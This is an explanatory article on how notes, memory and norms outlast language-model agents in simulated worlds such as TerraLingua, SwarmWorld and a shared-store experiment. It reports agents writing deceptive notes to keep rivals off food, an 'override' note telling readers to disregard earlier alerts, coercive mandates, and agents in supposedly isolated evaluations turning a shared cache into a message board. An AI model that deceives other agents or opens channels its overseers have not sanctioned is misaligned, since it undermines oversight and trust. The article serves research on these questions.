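# How artifacts and norms persist in simulated worlds of many agents

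## What can outlast an agent, and where it is stored

Researchers who study artificial societies place many software agents in one simulated world and record what the agents do to one another and to their surroundings. In some of these worlds, the things agents make and the habits they form remain after the agents are gone. Suppose an agent finds a patch of food, writes the note "food twelve steps north", and dies. Later, another agent that never met the first walks onto the same square, reads the note, and turns north instead of east.

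An *agent* is a program or person that perceives a world and acts in it. Here it is usually a program driven by a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The example is set in a *persistent world*, whose state carries on when individual agents leave, die or are replaced. The note is an *artifact*, an object that an agent makes and that stays in the world, such as a building, a rule text or a piece of running code. Writer and reader must count steps in the same way, though several ways would work equally well. Their shared way of counting is a *convention*, a way of coordinating that agents follow because others follow it. If agents come to believe that anyone who finds food ought to post a note, and complain about those who don't, they have a *norm*. An *institution* is a lasting set of rules, roles and procedures that organises many agents, such as a register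 of food notes with a keeper, a procedure for corrections and a penalty for false entries. All of these face *turnover*, the replacement of a population's members over time. One full replacement is a generation.

Studies define norms and institutions differently. *TerraLingua* (2026), which describes a grid world where language-model agents forage, reproduce and die, uses a second language model to label what the agents did. Its labelling guide defines cultural norms as the "emergence of shared rules or standards of behavior", with no mention of approval or punishment, and reserves "institutionalization" for persistent rule systems that a group enforces. But its separate scheme for sorting artifacts classifies a shared wiki as an institutional structure, with no enforcement required. A count of norms or institutions is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used.

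### How a language-model agent runs

*AI Agent Behavioral Science* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines an AI agent as an autonomous system that perceives its environment and acts to achieve certain goals, and distinguishes the agent from the model inside it. A language model by itself turns one text into another. It becomes part of an agent when a surrounding program supplies memory, planning, tools and some way to act.

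In each turn of *TerraLingua*, the world's program first builds a prompt for each agent. One part of the prompt gives the physical rules, which are the same for every agent. The other part describes the agent's current situation: the food, artifacts and other agents within sight, messages from neighbours, its energy and remaining lifetime, its personality scores, the objects it carries, a short memory text from the previous turn, and the actions it can take. The model replies with a short structured text that contains one action and its details, an optional message to neighbours, and a new memory text. The program collects all the agents' replies, executes them in random order, updates the grid, and builds the next round of prompts.

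Nothing in this cycle changes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it turns a prompt into a reply. One turn can therefore influence a later one only through something stored outside the weights. An agent dies when it runs out of energy or time. The program then stops building prompts for it, and its name and memory text drop out of the simulation, while the same model keeps generating replies for the surviving agents. Words such as "read", "remember" and "die" are shorthand for these operations. *Generative Agents* (Park, Morris and colleagues, 2023) includes the same caution about its own descriptions of simulated townspeople.

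### Five stores

A pattern that outlasts an agent must be stored in at least one of five places. In the table below, "the operator" is whoever runs the world and can change its rules, costs, prompts and contents.

| Store | Who can read it | Who can change it | What erases it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Nobody directly; the pattern shows only in behaviour | Whoever trains or selects the model | Retraining, or a switch to another model |
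| Private memory | The agent itself and the operator | The agent itself and the operator | Overflow, careless rewriting, death, a reset |
| Shared objects | Any agent with access, and the operator | Any agent with editing rights, and the operator | Deletion, overwriting, expiry, a wipe of the world |
| Rules in the world's code | The operator; agents see what the prompt discloses or what trial reveals | The operator | A new version of the code |
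| Behaviour of other agents | Agents who observe it or hear about it | Every agent who joins in or deviates | The loss of all carriers, or a general switch to another habit |

Model weights matter here mainly as an alternative explanation for behaviour that persists. A newborn agent usually runs on the same model as the agent that died, so the two may behave alike even if nothing passed between them. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training as a shared baseline across generations. *TerraLingua* links its agents' general friendliness to the training that steers widely used models towards cooperation. If the tenth generation shares food as readily as the first, an experimenter has to rule out this shared baseline before attributing the sharing to a tradition.

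Private memory is small and unreliable in many of these systems. Agents in *TerraLingua* are instructed to keep their memory text to 150 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and if they write more, the program keeps only the last 250. Because the agent rewrites the text at every turn, errors can enter long before it dies. In one published exchange, an agent recorded that it had "attempted steal 10 from being12". A turn later, its memory contained "being12 (recently stole 10)", which doesn't make clear who stole from whom.

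In AI Village, a project of the non-profit AI Digest, each of 15 agents adds a summary of its session to a running text document, according to Shaastra's magazine feature *How AI agents' societies evolve* (2026). Such a file can outlast its agent if the operator gives it to a successor. Najarro and colleagues include memory files, system prompts and configurations in what descendants could inherit.

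Shared objects can hold more, and they have the longest potential life of any store, but they are also the most exposed to other agents. A note in *TerraLingua* can be up to 500 tokens long, and its author chooses how long it will exist, with no upper limit, whereas an agent lives for at most 100 turns. But any agent standing on the note's square can edit, take or destroy it, whoever wrote it.

Agents can ignore a rule that another agent writes, but they cannot break one built into the simulation's code. If an agent posts a note forbidding theft, its neighbours can still choose the action "take energy", so the note works only to the extent that they heed it. No agent can extend its own lifespan, because the code offers no such action. The boundary between objects and code becomes less clear once agents can write software. Najarro and colleagues envisage a common pool where agents deposit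 tools and skills for others to inherit and recombine. Some agents could edit a tool in that pool, but for those that only encounter its effects, it would be almost like a fixed rule of the world.

A habit can persist through the behaviour of other agents without being written down. Deepak Akkil of the company Emergence AI told Shaastra that in Emergence World, its 2026 simulation, an agent who receives a hug tends to hug others within the next hour, and that crime spreads in the same way. This is a developer's remark, given without figures, but the mechanism is plausible because each agent's conduct enters the next agent's prompt. A habit stored this way lasts only if some agents who have it are still present when newcomers arrive, so unlike a note on the ground, it is lost if the whole population dies at once.

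Some inheritance does not fit neatly into the table's categories. When a *TerraLingua* agent reproduces, the world's code copies the parent's scores on traits such as openness and dominance to the offspring, altering each with a probability of one half. The scores appear in the offspring's prompts and shape behavior for generations, although no agent wrote them down.

### From Sugarscape to worlds with death

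Artificial societies existed before language models. In Sugarscape, which Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell published in 1996, simple agents gather sugar on a grid. Najarro and colleagues cite it as a case where social stratification arises although all agents follow identical, hand-written rules. Those agents had no natural language, so they could not leave texts for later agents to reinterpret. In Smallville, the town that Park and colleagues built in 2023, each of 25 agents had a language model and a *memory stream*, a running record of its experience in plain words. A retrieval step selected entries by relevance, recency and importance, and the agents' reflections and plans were added to the stream. The researchers gave one agent the idea of a Valentine's Day party. Over two days of game time, the invitation spread through conversation, and agents arrived together at the right hour. This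 coordination depended on each agent's private memory, and common errors were failing to retrieve the right memories or embellishing them. The trial had no turnover of generations, so it could not show whether a party tradition would have outlasted the agents who started it.

By 2026 several groups had moved to harsher or longer-running worlds. *TerraLingua* combines scarce food and short lives with runs of up to 3,000 turns, or thirty maximum lifespans. Emergence World ran for two weeks, with a currency and town hall meetings. Shaastra gives a duration of 435 days for AI Village, where agents work in sessions of a few hours and deal with the real world as well as with each other. These durations can't be compared directly, since Smallville's 48 hours are game time and *TerraLingua* counts turns. For the study of persistence, death matters more than the length of the run, because a long run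 with a fixed cast tests only whether agents can keep something going, not whether it can continue without them.

### Traces and inherited surroundings

The French zoologist Pierre-Paul Grassé coined *stigmergy* in 1959 to explain how termites build. The soil that one termite deposits prompts the next to add more, so the nest rises without a plan or an exchange of instructions. In general, stigmergy is coordination through traces left in a shared environment, without direct messages. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists several forms among language-model agents, including shared documents, code repositories, annotations on a common text, and task queues that some agents fill and others empty. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can store part of its memory in the environment, to be rediscovered later.

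An ant's scent trail evaporates unless other ants renew it, so a trail to an exhausted food source fades by itself. The analogy with insects is limited because a text with no expiry date stays just as legible after it becomes false.

*Niche construction* theory, which John Odling-Smee, Kevin Laland and Marcus Feldman set out in a 2003 book, starts from the fact that organisms change their surroundings and so change which traits help them survive and reproduce. A beaver's dam, for example, creates a pond, where some traits are more useful than others. If the changed surroundings last into the next generation, the offspring receive an *ecological inheritance* along with their genes.

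Stigmergy and ecological inheritance overlap but differ. In stigmergy, a trace prompts an action, possibly by the same agent that left it a minute earlier. Ecological inheritance concerns the conditions a later generation is born into, which affect newcomers whether or not they read anything. For example, newcomers cannot feed on ground that earlier agents have stripped. Artifacts in *TerraLingua* consist only of text and cannot directly alter food or movement, so an inherited note has an effect only if an agent reads it. In a world where agents can build walls or run code, later agents would also inherit artifacts that affect them directly.

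### Existing, in use, and making a difference

An object exists as long as the world's state contains it. It is in use when later agents read, cite, copy or run it. It changes behaviour only if those agents act differently than they would have without it. Writers on agent societies easily assume that an object matters because it still exists, and this assumption is riskier with language models than with older simulations. In Sugarscape, a rule fires whenever its condition holds, whereas Najarro and colleagues stress that a language-model agent may invoke a tool or ignore it, and may pass an artifact on or let it lapse.

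In one set of runs in *TerraLingua*, agents could create artifacts that no agent could perceive afterwards, so the artifacts existed but could not be used. Artifacts that are used but have little effect are harder to spot. One note from the paper's runs reads "Food is at (6,6)". Coordinates in that world are relative to the agent's position, and an agent can read a note only if it is carrying the note or is on the same square. A reader on the original square has the same field of view as the writer had, so the note either repeats what the reader can already see or is wrong. At best, it hints that food may appear there again. If an agent carries the note three squares east, the coordinates refer to a different place.

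The closest reported case to the dead forager example is a series of path markers in the same study. One agent made them to find its own way, and others later used them to navigate and find food. This account is based on logs and a language model's reconstruction of which artifacts influenced which. Nobody reran the world without the markers to see whether the later agents would have found the food anyway.

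This kind of test is called an *ablation*. It removes one component to see what depended on it. *Emergent Collective Memory in Decentralized Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Khushiyant, 2025) reports several ablations on simulated foragers that follow simple scoring rules and contain no language model. Depending on the version, the agents could keep private memories, leave traces on the grid, do both or do neither. Each version ran 50 times for 100 steps. The scores below combine exploration, food and coordination.

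| Version | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Neither memory nor traces | 927 |
| Traces only | 910 |
| Random movement | 1,117 |
| Memory only | 1,564 |
| Memory and traces | 1,654 |

Agents that had traces but no memory did worse than agents that wandered at random. Adding traces to memory raised the score by about 6 per cent, which is small compared with the variation between runs (the standard deviation exceeded 320 points in both versions). Khushiyant concludes that agents need some means of interpreting traces. The model's design probably explains part of the result, because a trace works by strengthening an entry in the reader's memory, and an agent without memory has no entry to strengthen. But on larger grids with more than about one agent per five squares, traces beat memory by 36 to 41 per cent on the combined measure, although the agents gathered food less efficiently. These figures come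 from a single-author preprint and do not carry over directly to language-model agents, whose weights let them interpret a note even when their private memory is empty.

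## How an object left in the world changes what later agents do

Khushiyant's foragers could respond to a trace only in the ways their scoring rules allowed. A language-model agent that finds a sentence on the ground can follow it, argue with it, copy it or ignore it. *TerraLingua*, from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, comes closest to an ablation of such sentences, in the runs where artifacts were invisible once made.

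### How a note reaches a decision

Suppose an agent has left an artifact called "North Trail" with the text "danger nearby", an example from the paper, and a second agent comes within sight of it. The second agent's prompt lists every non-empty square in view, showing food as a number and the artifact only by name. To get the text, the agent has to walk to the square, which uses one unit of energy per turn. When it arrives, the world's program puts the full text into its next prompt and adds the actions that involve the artifact to its list of options. The model then outputs one action, perhaps a move south, away from the supposed danger, and the agent will meet different food and neighbours as a result. If the agent rewrites the note instead, the next visitor will find the new text.

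In this world, a note's text enters an agent's prompt automatically when the agent reaches it, so a "reader" may only have been passing on its way to food. Agents can also see a note's name from a few squares away, so one that sees "HighValue FoodAlert" can act on those words without ever reaching the note.

The grid measured 50 by 50 squares and wrapped around at the edges. Each run began with 20 agents in random positions, each with 50 units of energy and randomly drawn personality scores. Producing an offspring used 50 units of energy. A run ended early if all the agents died. All agents ran on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers ran each condition five times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices.

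In the main condition, food was scarce and clustered, and making artifacts used no energy. Agents read in their prompt that they had no set goal, but also that there were "artifact effects" to discover. Since artifacts only carry text, this wording may have made agents more interested in them than the rules alone would have.

### When no agent could see the artifacts

The table compares the main condition with runs in which artifacts were invisible, and with runs in which each prompt contained the last 20 turns of the agent's observations and actions instead of only the last turn. A *lineage* is a chain of artifacts in which each reuses or modifies an earlier one. All figures are averages over five runs.

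| Measure | Main condition | Invisible artifacts | Long memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until the population died out or the run ended | 1,671 | 2,251 | 755 |
| Artifacts made per agent | 5.31 | 3.29 | 2.84 |
| Links in the deepest lineage of a run | 175 | 51 | 200 |

Populations that could not see artifacts lasted about 35 per cent longer, so access to earlier agents' texts did not help these societies survive. *TerraLingua* attributes the difference to lower cognitive demands. Artifacts can be long, and a square or an inventory can hold several, so hiding them shortens the prompt considerably. It also frees the turns that agents would spend walking to artifacts, editing them and carrying them. The survival figures cannot separate these effects from the effect of the artifacts' content.

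The long-memory runs make the length of the prompt a more likely cause. Those agents had the most text to process, and their populations lasted less than half as long as those in the main condition. Plentiful food did not save populations with the same long history in their prompts. Survival fell as the amount of text rose, but with five runs per condition, one early extinction can change an average substantially. A better control, which the study lacked, would have kept the notes visible but filled them with irrelevant text of the same length.

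Agents that could not see artifacts also made 38 per cent fewer of them. According to the paper, seeing artifacts prompts agents to make more, as when an agent writes a reply to an offer of collaboration. This explanation fits the numbers. The program logs every artifact created, so the count does not depend on interpretation.

The social comparisons depend on labels from a second language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. It read the agents' logs, chose labels from a fixed list, and supported each one with a quotation. It then checked its labels against the logs. The paper mentions a comparison of these labels with human assessments but reports no result.

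By these labels, agents were less cooperative when no artifacts were visible. Altruism fell to 0.31 labels per agent, and aggression was higher than in any other condition, at 0.12. Collective memory (0.547) and division of labour (0.213) were at their lowest. The agents also split into more communities than in any other condition, averaging 16.6 per run.

Some of these differences follow partly from the definitions. The labelling guide counts any shared storage of information "via artifacts, messages, or spatial organization" as collective memory, so hiding artifacts removes one of the three ways to qualify for the label. An algorithm groups agents into communities by the strength of their ties. A sighting adds 0.1 to a tie, a message 0.5, a gift of energy 1, an exchange of artifacts 5 and a parental link 10. If agents can't exchange artifacts, the second-strongest kind of tie disappears,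 and the network would probably break into more pieces even if the agents were just as sociable. Longer runs also contain more agents to sort into communities.

The findings on altruism and aggression are more reliable, since neither definition mentions artifacts. Agents also took energy from one another far more often when artifacts were invisible, according to a simple count of actions that required no labelling. This is the study's best evidence that visible artifacts changed how agents treated each other. Many of the published notes promote cooperation, and an agent that repeatedly sees such text in its prompt may be more likely to cooperate. But the shorter prompt is a possible cause here too.

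By contrast, labels for cultural norms were most frequent where artifacts were invisible, at 0.63 per community. The paper concludes that agents can pass on norms by talking, and that the high count suggests the norms were short-lived because nothing visible preserved them. That may be right, but the study did not measure how long any norm lasted. Going by the counts alone, agents did not need artifacts to form what the model labelled as norms.

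Where artifacts were visible, an average of 41 per cent of the agents in an artifact's community read it, against 6 per cent of agents outside. These artifacts were therefore in use, in the sense defined earlier, and did not merely exist. The gap between the two percentages is hard to interpret because reading depends on location, and members of a community tend to share a neighbourhood. Passing an artifact to another agent also strengthens the tie that puts both in the same community, so the communities partly reflect who read what. The percentages also combine an author's contemporaries with agents born after the author's death.

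### How the lineages were reconstructed

Whenever an agent created or modified an artifact, another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, later received the new text, the agent's reasoning, observations, messages and memory from that moment, and a list of earlier artifacts. It picked the ones that had inspired the new text or that the agent had reused, extended or modified. It scored its confidence in each proposed ancestor from 0 to 1, and the researchers measured depth using only links that scored at least 0.7. An artifact's depth is the number of links on the longest path back to an artifact without ancestors.

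Shallow lineages are almost inevitable when agents cannot read one another's artifacts, so it is surprising that the deepest chains still averaged 51 links. An agent could carry an idea forward in its private memory text or pass it on in a message. The labelling model may also have mistaken resemblance for descent, since all agents ran on the same model and tended to write alike. The 51 links are therefore a rough baseline for how much ancestry this method finds without reading. The main condition averaged 175 links, more than three times as many, even though its runs were shorter, so reading probably contributed.

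The deepest chain had 175 links, but the average run in the main condition covered fewer than 17 full lifespans, which leaves less than ten turns per link. Most links must therefore join artifacts made within a single lifespan, and an agent that kept revising its own notes could have added many of them. Depth measures how often agents built on existing text, but it is a poor measure of how much of that text came from agents that had died.

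The long-memory runs produced the deepest chains of the three conditions in the table, adding a link more than once every four turns. But the paper concludes that longer private histories did not improve cultural development, because populations with long memories died sooner and made fewer artifacts. Both can be true, since agents with more context may build on earlier texts more readily while managing their food less well. But the longer history also gave the labelling model more material to search for ancestors. The long-memory networks had few hubs (artifacts with many ancestors and many descendants), whereas the main condition produced some of the largest.

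Most of what agents built was repetitive. The researchers had Claude score each artifact from 0 to 5 for its novelty compared with everything written earlier in the same run. In the main condition, only 0.4 per cent of artifacts scored above 3.

### What the lineages contain

One lineage in the main condition begins with notes in which agents record their first meetings and propose to collaborate. In later notes, agents turn these proposals into a list of shared projects, which they then refine. The lineage branches into a formal energy-sharing protocol and a detailed master plan, and later versions add information from notes that map food. Each stage makes more sense in light of the one before, and the final texts combine information from several agents.

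Whether the protocol led anyone to share more energy is a separate question. Energy moves between agents only when one of them chooses the action "give" or "take". The text of an "energy share hub" from turn 23 of the study read "Activate to transfer 10 energy", although the world contained nothing to activate. Cognizant's *What Happens When AI Agents Build Societies* (2026), the lab's own account for a general audience, presents the hub as a tool for distributing energy when resources were scarce. An "energy sharing portal" from turn 24 had instructions to use the "give" action, which would have worked. A test of the protocol would measure how often agents gave energy before and after reading it, and compare the change with that of agents in similar circumstances who never came across it. The researchers have released the data, so others could attempt this.

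A smaller example gives firmer evidence that an artifact can influence agents after its author dies. At turn 324, an agent posted "HighValue FoodAlert", which directed "all units" to food worth 386 units of energy. At turn 434, in an artifact called "SupremeOverride", another agent told readers to disregard all previous alerts and declared that the food alert "is bad". Agents live at most 100 turns, and 110 had passed, so the first agent was already dead. The second agent could have learned of the alert from a message or a revised copy, but it is unlikely to have named an alert that never existed.

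Agents also used artifacts to mislead. One agent wrote "FoodWarning1", which warned that food was sparse to the south. In its recorded reasoning, the agent hoped to keep others away and have a clear path. Cognizant notes that such a text could change how other agents moved and competed for food, but neither account reports that any agent turned back because of it.

The best-known sequence began late in one run, at turn 2603, with a "command beacon" ordering all beings to report to (0,6) and threatening "decisive action" against those who did not. A second order followed nine turns later. Between turns 2664 and 2707, agents posted four texts in favour of autonomy, the last of which, "freedom manifesto final", included the statement "Mandates are outdated". At turn 2790, a new mandate threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. The exchange lasted 187 turns, so no agent can have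 lived through all of it. The final manifesto's attack on mandates suggests that its author knew of the earlier orders.

*TerraLingua* describes the sequence as a cycle of command, resistance and renewed enforcement. The only published evidence for the cycle is the texts, with no record of agents gathering at (0,6), refusing to go or suffering for their refusal. Agents away from the order would have had difficulty obeying it, since coordinates are relative. The texts do show that agents took up political language they had probably met in artifacts or messages, and opposed it.

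The same caution applies to the study's four categories of artifact. Routine and informational artifacts include greetings and food locations. Procedural artifacts set out plans or divide tasks, such as a note from turn 127 that assigned agents to different quarters of the map. Institutional artifacts describe lasting shared systems, such as the wiki mentioned earlier, which had a list of contributors. Governance artifacts contain rules, ideology or claims to leadership. Claude Haiku 4.5 assigned each artifact to one category, with instructions to choose the more complex category when in doubt.

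The classification prompt contained only an artifact's name and text, so the category label is not evidence that anyone used the artifact. An artifact can be described as an institution in its own text even if nobody uses it. The wiki's list of contributors is some evidence of use. The labels are also debatable. The food alert and the override were both labeled informational, although both contain directions for readers, and the classification instructions put attempts to influence others' actions in the procedural category.

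The paper infers *path dependence* from the deep lineages. Under path dependence, a later outcome depends on the order of earlier events as well as on the starting conditions and rules. The paper says that early artifacts "constrain and channel subsequent development". A lineage shows that later texts drew on earlier ones, but not that a different early text would have led to a different outcome. Agents that run on the same cooperative model and face the same food shortage might arrive at an energy-sharing protocol from many starting points.

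To find out how an artifact changes what later agents do, researchers would have to save a world at an early turn, remove or replace one artifact, and run the world forward many times. They would also need to rerun untouched copies to measure how much the histories diverge by chance alone. The five runs per condition can't replace this experiment because each run starts with agents in different positions and with different personalities. The paper's claim that differences between runs "can be traced back to specific innovations" is therefore an interpretation of the logs made after the runs.

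### A test that changes only who can see

A later experiment by Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (2026), *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, holds the prompts constant and changes only whether agents can see one another's entries. The question came from an incident in July 2026, when agents in supposedly isolated OpenAI evaluations turned a shared software cache into a message board. To study how this can happen, the researchers built a much smaller world with no map, food or death. A second researcher then replicated this experiment, not *TerraLingua*, by rebuilding it from a written protocol without access to the first system.

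Each world contains four agents and a store where they can save named values. The prompt describes the store as a convenience for the agent's own work and does not mention other agents. Each agent has at most 20 turns, and in each turn it can list the names in the store, read a value, write a value or submit its answer. Two agents have self-contained arithmetic problems, and the other two each have half of a joint problem.

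In one published world, one agent had to compute C_B, the sum of the digits of 861298, and another had to compute C_A, the sum of the digits of 659838. Both had to report C_A times C_B, but neither knew the other's number. Both checked their shared store and found it empty. One then saved C_B = 34 and the other saved C_A = 39. When they listed the store's contents again, each saw the name of the value it lacked, read the value and submitted the correct product, 1,326.

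The other two agents in that world had different number sequences, and both saved their answers under the name "eighth_term", so the second entry overwrote the first. When the first agent read the entry back, it found 77 instead of its own 52, noted that the stored value was incorrect and submitted 52. A count of reads would include this read, although the artifact did not change the answer. The researchers therefore counted reads and correct joint answers separately.

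The experiments covered nine models from three companies, usually in 50 worlds each. In the original laboratory, agents running on GPT-6 Astra or GPT-5.4 read an entry by another agent in all 50 worlds. Agents running on Gemini 3.7 Flash did so in none of 100, because the agents with the joint problem never saved their results, which left nothing to find. Across both laboratories, an agent saw another agent's entry in a listing in 501 valid worlds, and went on to read one in 493 of them. Most of the differences between models came from whether agents wrote anything down.

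The researchers locked each stage of the work by exchanging *hashes* of designs and results before they exchanged the results themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, and it changes if anyone alters the contents. The paper reports a lapse in the main study, where the original laboratory ran most of its worlds after its researcher had seen early figures from the rebuilt version.

The most direct evidence about cause comes from comparisons in an extension that both laboratories ran on 3 and 4 November 2026, after locking its design. One version gave each agent a private store without changing the prompt. Another left out the instruction "check your workspace again before submitting". A third put both halves of the joint problem in each store before the agents started.

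The table gives the results for GPT-6 Astra as the number of worlds out of 50. The first number in each pair comes from the original laboratory and the second from the rebuilt one.

| Version of the world | An agent with half the problem wrote to the store | Both agents gave the correct joint answer |
|---|---|---|
| Shared store, with the instruction to check again | 50 / 50 | 49 / 47 |
| Private store, with the instruction | 50 / 50 | 0 / 0 |
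| Shared store, without the instruction | 28 / 23 | 1 / 0 |
| Private store, without the instruction | 27 / 20 | 0 / 0 |
| Shared store that already held both halves, with the instruction | 34 / 25 | 50 / 50 |

These results support the claim that an object one agent leaves in a shared place can change what another agent does. The shared and private versions differed only in whether agents could see one another's entries, so neither prompt length nor the choice of actions can explain the difference in the first two rows. The zeros for private stores are unsurprising, since an agent without the other half could succeed only by guessing. The 49 and 47 successes with a shared store are more informative because they show that agents used the entries almost every time, although nobody had told them that anyone else would write there.

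Visibility also changed how agents spent their turns. GPT-6 Astra agents performed more store operations when their stores were private, with 6.2 per agent instead of 5.0 in the original laboratory and 8.5 instead of 5.3 in the rebuilt one. They kept listing and rereading their stores, but the missing value never arrived.

The store that already held both halves is the closest match to an inherited note, because the values were there before any agent arrived and carried no author's name. Agents on all four models tested found and used them. With the values available, Gemini 3.7 Flash succeeded in all 50 worlds in both laboratories, after never producing a joint success in the main study.

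The task made this unusually easy because it named the missing value, the store used the same name, and the value was correct. A *TerraLingua* agent that finds a survival guide has to judge whether the guide is relevant, current and honest, and may lose food by acting on it. The store experiment also has no turnover of agents, so it cannot show that texts accumulate over generations or make agents more altruistic. It neither supports nor weakens the larger claims in *TerraLingua* about culture and institutions.

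Some of the numbers also depend on technical details. In the rebuilt laboratory's first round, which used its own wording, a strict rule for reading replies disqualified all 50 Claude Haiku 4.5 worlds because the model tended to write a sentence before its command. With the original wording and a more tolerant rule, none of the model's worlds were disqualified. GPT-5.4 mini sometimes sent several commands at once through one laboratory's connection but not through the other's. In the extension, its agents read another agent's entry in 33 of 50 worlds in the original laboratory and in 6 of 29 valid worlds in the rebuilt one. The results for GPT-6 Astra were not affected by this problem and agreed closely between the two laboratories.

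The agents do not seem to have written for others to read. GPT-6 Astra agents wrote about as often to a private store as to a shared one, as the table shows. The two prompts were identical, so the agents could not tell the stores apart. Abrahamsson and colleagues searched the recorded reasoning in the original laboratory's main study and found that only 21 of the 381 agents that had half the problem and read another agent's entry mentioned another party. The entries were working notes that happened to be stored where other agents could use them, which makes this a case of stigmergy.

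Whether an agent found those notes depended on when it looked. In the extension's shared-store runs, every agent with half the problem listed the store on its first turn, when the store was still empty. With the instruction to check again, 99 of 100 such GPT-6 Astra agents in the original laboratory and 97 of 100 in the rebuilt one listed the store again after their partner had written to it, and all of those agents read the entry. Without the instruction, none listed it again. Some had already submitted their answers by the time their partner wrote, but 13 agents in one laboratory and 15 in the other were still working after the missing value was in the store.

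## What keeps objects and records in use after their makers are gone

In the experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues, agents missed a value in the store even though they had shared a task with the partner who wrote it. An object is even easier to overlook once its maker has gone for good, because nobody left knows where it is, what it was for or which parts are out of date. Some objects keep having effects because they run by themselves, and some texts stay current because later agents keep rewriting them. Many others remain in storage, where agents never open them, or open them and are misinformed.

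### Structures tested without their builders

Pal, Wang and Buehler of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released SwarmWorld in August 2026. Envisioning, a technology research institute, describes the design in its online glossary entry *SwarmWorld* (2026). Hundreds of language-model agents start out identical in a world with a map, materials and a fixed set of possible actions. Each agent perceives only its surroundings, including traces other agents have left there. The agents design structures and write controllers, which are code that determines how a structure responds to changing conditions. The experimenters then remove every agent, and a simulator exposes the structures to disturbances their builders never encountered.

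Suppose agents build a water tank with a valve and write a controller that opens the valve when the water passes a certain mark. After the agents are gone, the simulator produces heavier rain than any of them experienced. If they set the mark too high, the tank overflows, and nobody is left to lower it. The simulator is deterministic, so the same disturbance always affects the same structure in the same way.

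SwarmWorld avoids a weakness of *TerraLingua*, where the "energy share hub" was only a text. An agent in SwarmWorld can describe its structure however it likes, but the simulator alone determines whether the structure works. Removing the agents also separates the effect of sound design from that of constant repair, since either could keep a building standing for a thousand turns in an inhabited world.

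A passed test shows that an artifact can still function, but not that later agents would use it. The evidence on reuse comes from the period when the agents were still present. Envisioning reports that most reuse began when an agent physically observed an existing artifact, and less began through communication between agents. Agents can discover an object in their path without a catalogue or a recommendation. But discovery then depends on where agents go, so they could miss a good machine in a remote corner and use a mediocre one on a busy route instead.

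Agents could also inherit a controller by reading its code and running it again, which Envisioning calls "executable inheritance". Running the original code reproduces the original behaviour, including any faults, and lets the agent see the result in the world, whereas an agent that copies a description of a machine may drop a detail without noticing.

The agents became explorers, builders, caretakers and coordinators without being assigned roles. They changed roles as the society's stock of technologies matured, perhaps because a caretaker has little to do until something worth maintaining exists. The paper describes the mature society as a set of "persistent, modular technological neighborhoods" (quoted by Stephen Downes, 2026). A few local hubs and connecting agents or artifacts linked these neighborhoods. Since the agents began identical, their differences must have come from what each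 one encountered and from chance in the model's replies.

To find out what the shared world contributed, the researchers compared the societies with a *best-of-N* baseline, in which many searches run in isolation and only the best result counts. This baseline is hard to beat because repetition alone greatly improves the odds. If a single search has a 5 per cent chance of finding an excellent design, the chance that at least one of fifty independent searches finds one is 92 per cent.

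The shared societies developed broader and more resilient collections of technology than the isolated searches did, but isolated search remained competitive at producing the single strongest artifact. Downes quotes the paper's phrase for this, a "bounded form of swarm advantage". Interaction helped most when success depended on building and maintaining many technologies together, and least when the aim was one record-setting object.

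A plausible reason is that an agent in a shared world can start from a pump that another agent has already got working, while an isolated searcher has to invent every part. But agents who can see one another's work may also settle on the first decent design, so fewer of them try independently for an exceptional one. Envisioning reports that explicit cultural mechanisms increased collaboration, but whether the technology worked better depended on the outcome measured and the length of time. Neither Envisioning nor Downes gives the size of these effects, so their accounts support little more than the direction of the results.

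### A store that decays

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes a world where keeping a text legible takes repeated work. Three agents share a store of named entries. They can list the names, read, overwrite or append to an entry, and message each other.

Each cycle, the program calls each agent with the instruction "You are a curious and creative agent. Explore and play!" and a second line such as "Cycle 26. Continue your work." It passes on nothing from earlier cycles, so the agent has to use the store and its inbox to find out what it was working on. For the purposes of persistence, each agent lasts one cycle, although its successor runs on the same model.

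After each cycle, the program damages the contents of the store and the inboxes. The probability that it corrupts a letter or digit depends on *a*, the number of cycles since an agent wrote the text. Jones and Hauert use an S-shaped curve with a midpoint of 10 cycles and a slope of 0.5, which in its standard form is

p(a) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5 × (a − 10)))

This makes about 3 per cent of the letters wrong at three cycles, 50 per cent at ten and 95 per cent at sixteen, when the program deletes the text. Until then, the spaces, punctuation and entry's name stay intact. At 3 per cent, a 500-character note has roughly a dozen wrong letters and a language model can still read it easily, but at 50 per cent little of it is readable.

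When an agent appends to an entry, the new text has its own age and the older text keeps decaying, so the beginning of a story built this way becomes illegible while the ending is still clear. To keep old content, an agent has to read it while it is still legible, restate it and write it again. Rewriting resets the text's age, but it counts toward the agent's limit of 5,000 characters per cycle for entries and messages combined, which leaves less room for anything new. The prompts and tool descriptions do not mention decay, so agents could infer it only from damaged text.

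The main experiment had ten runs of 100 cycles each. Five runs used two agents on Moonshot's Kimi K2 and one on Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and the other five used one agent each on Claude Sonnet 4.5, Kimi and Gemini. The store grew to around 100 entries in the runs without Claude and to more than 150 in the runs with it. The three agents together opened only about eight different entries per cycle, so most of the store went unread in any given cycle.

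Agents in every run came to put the cycle number in entry names, as in "cycle_47_summary", to help with retrieval. The number works well because it appears in every agent's prompt, so an agent in cycle 48 that knows nothing about cycle 47 can still recognise the latest summary. Between 40 and 98 per cent of the agents' output went into entries named this way, depending on the run.

Jones and Hauert sort the runs into three groups by strategy. For each group, the table shows the lowest and highest percentages among its runs.

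| Strategy | Runs | How agents stored text | Damaged share of the text they read from the store | Share of stored text that no agent read again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accumulators | 4 | Large entries, mostly extended by appending | 38–52% | 2–9% |
| Writers | 4 | Fresh entries each cycle, following fixed templates | 5–18% | 5–31% |
| Explorers | 2 | Hundreds of entries with long descriptive names | 20–41% | 36–43% |

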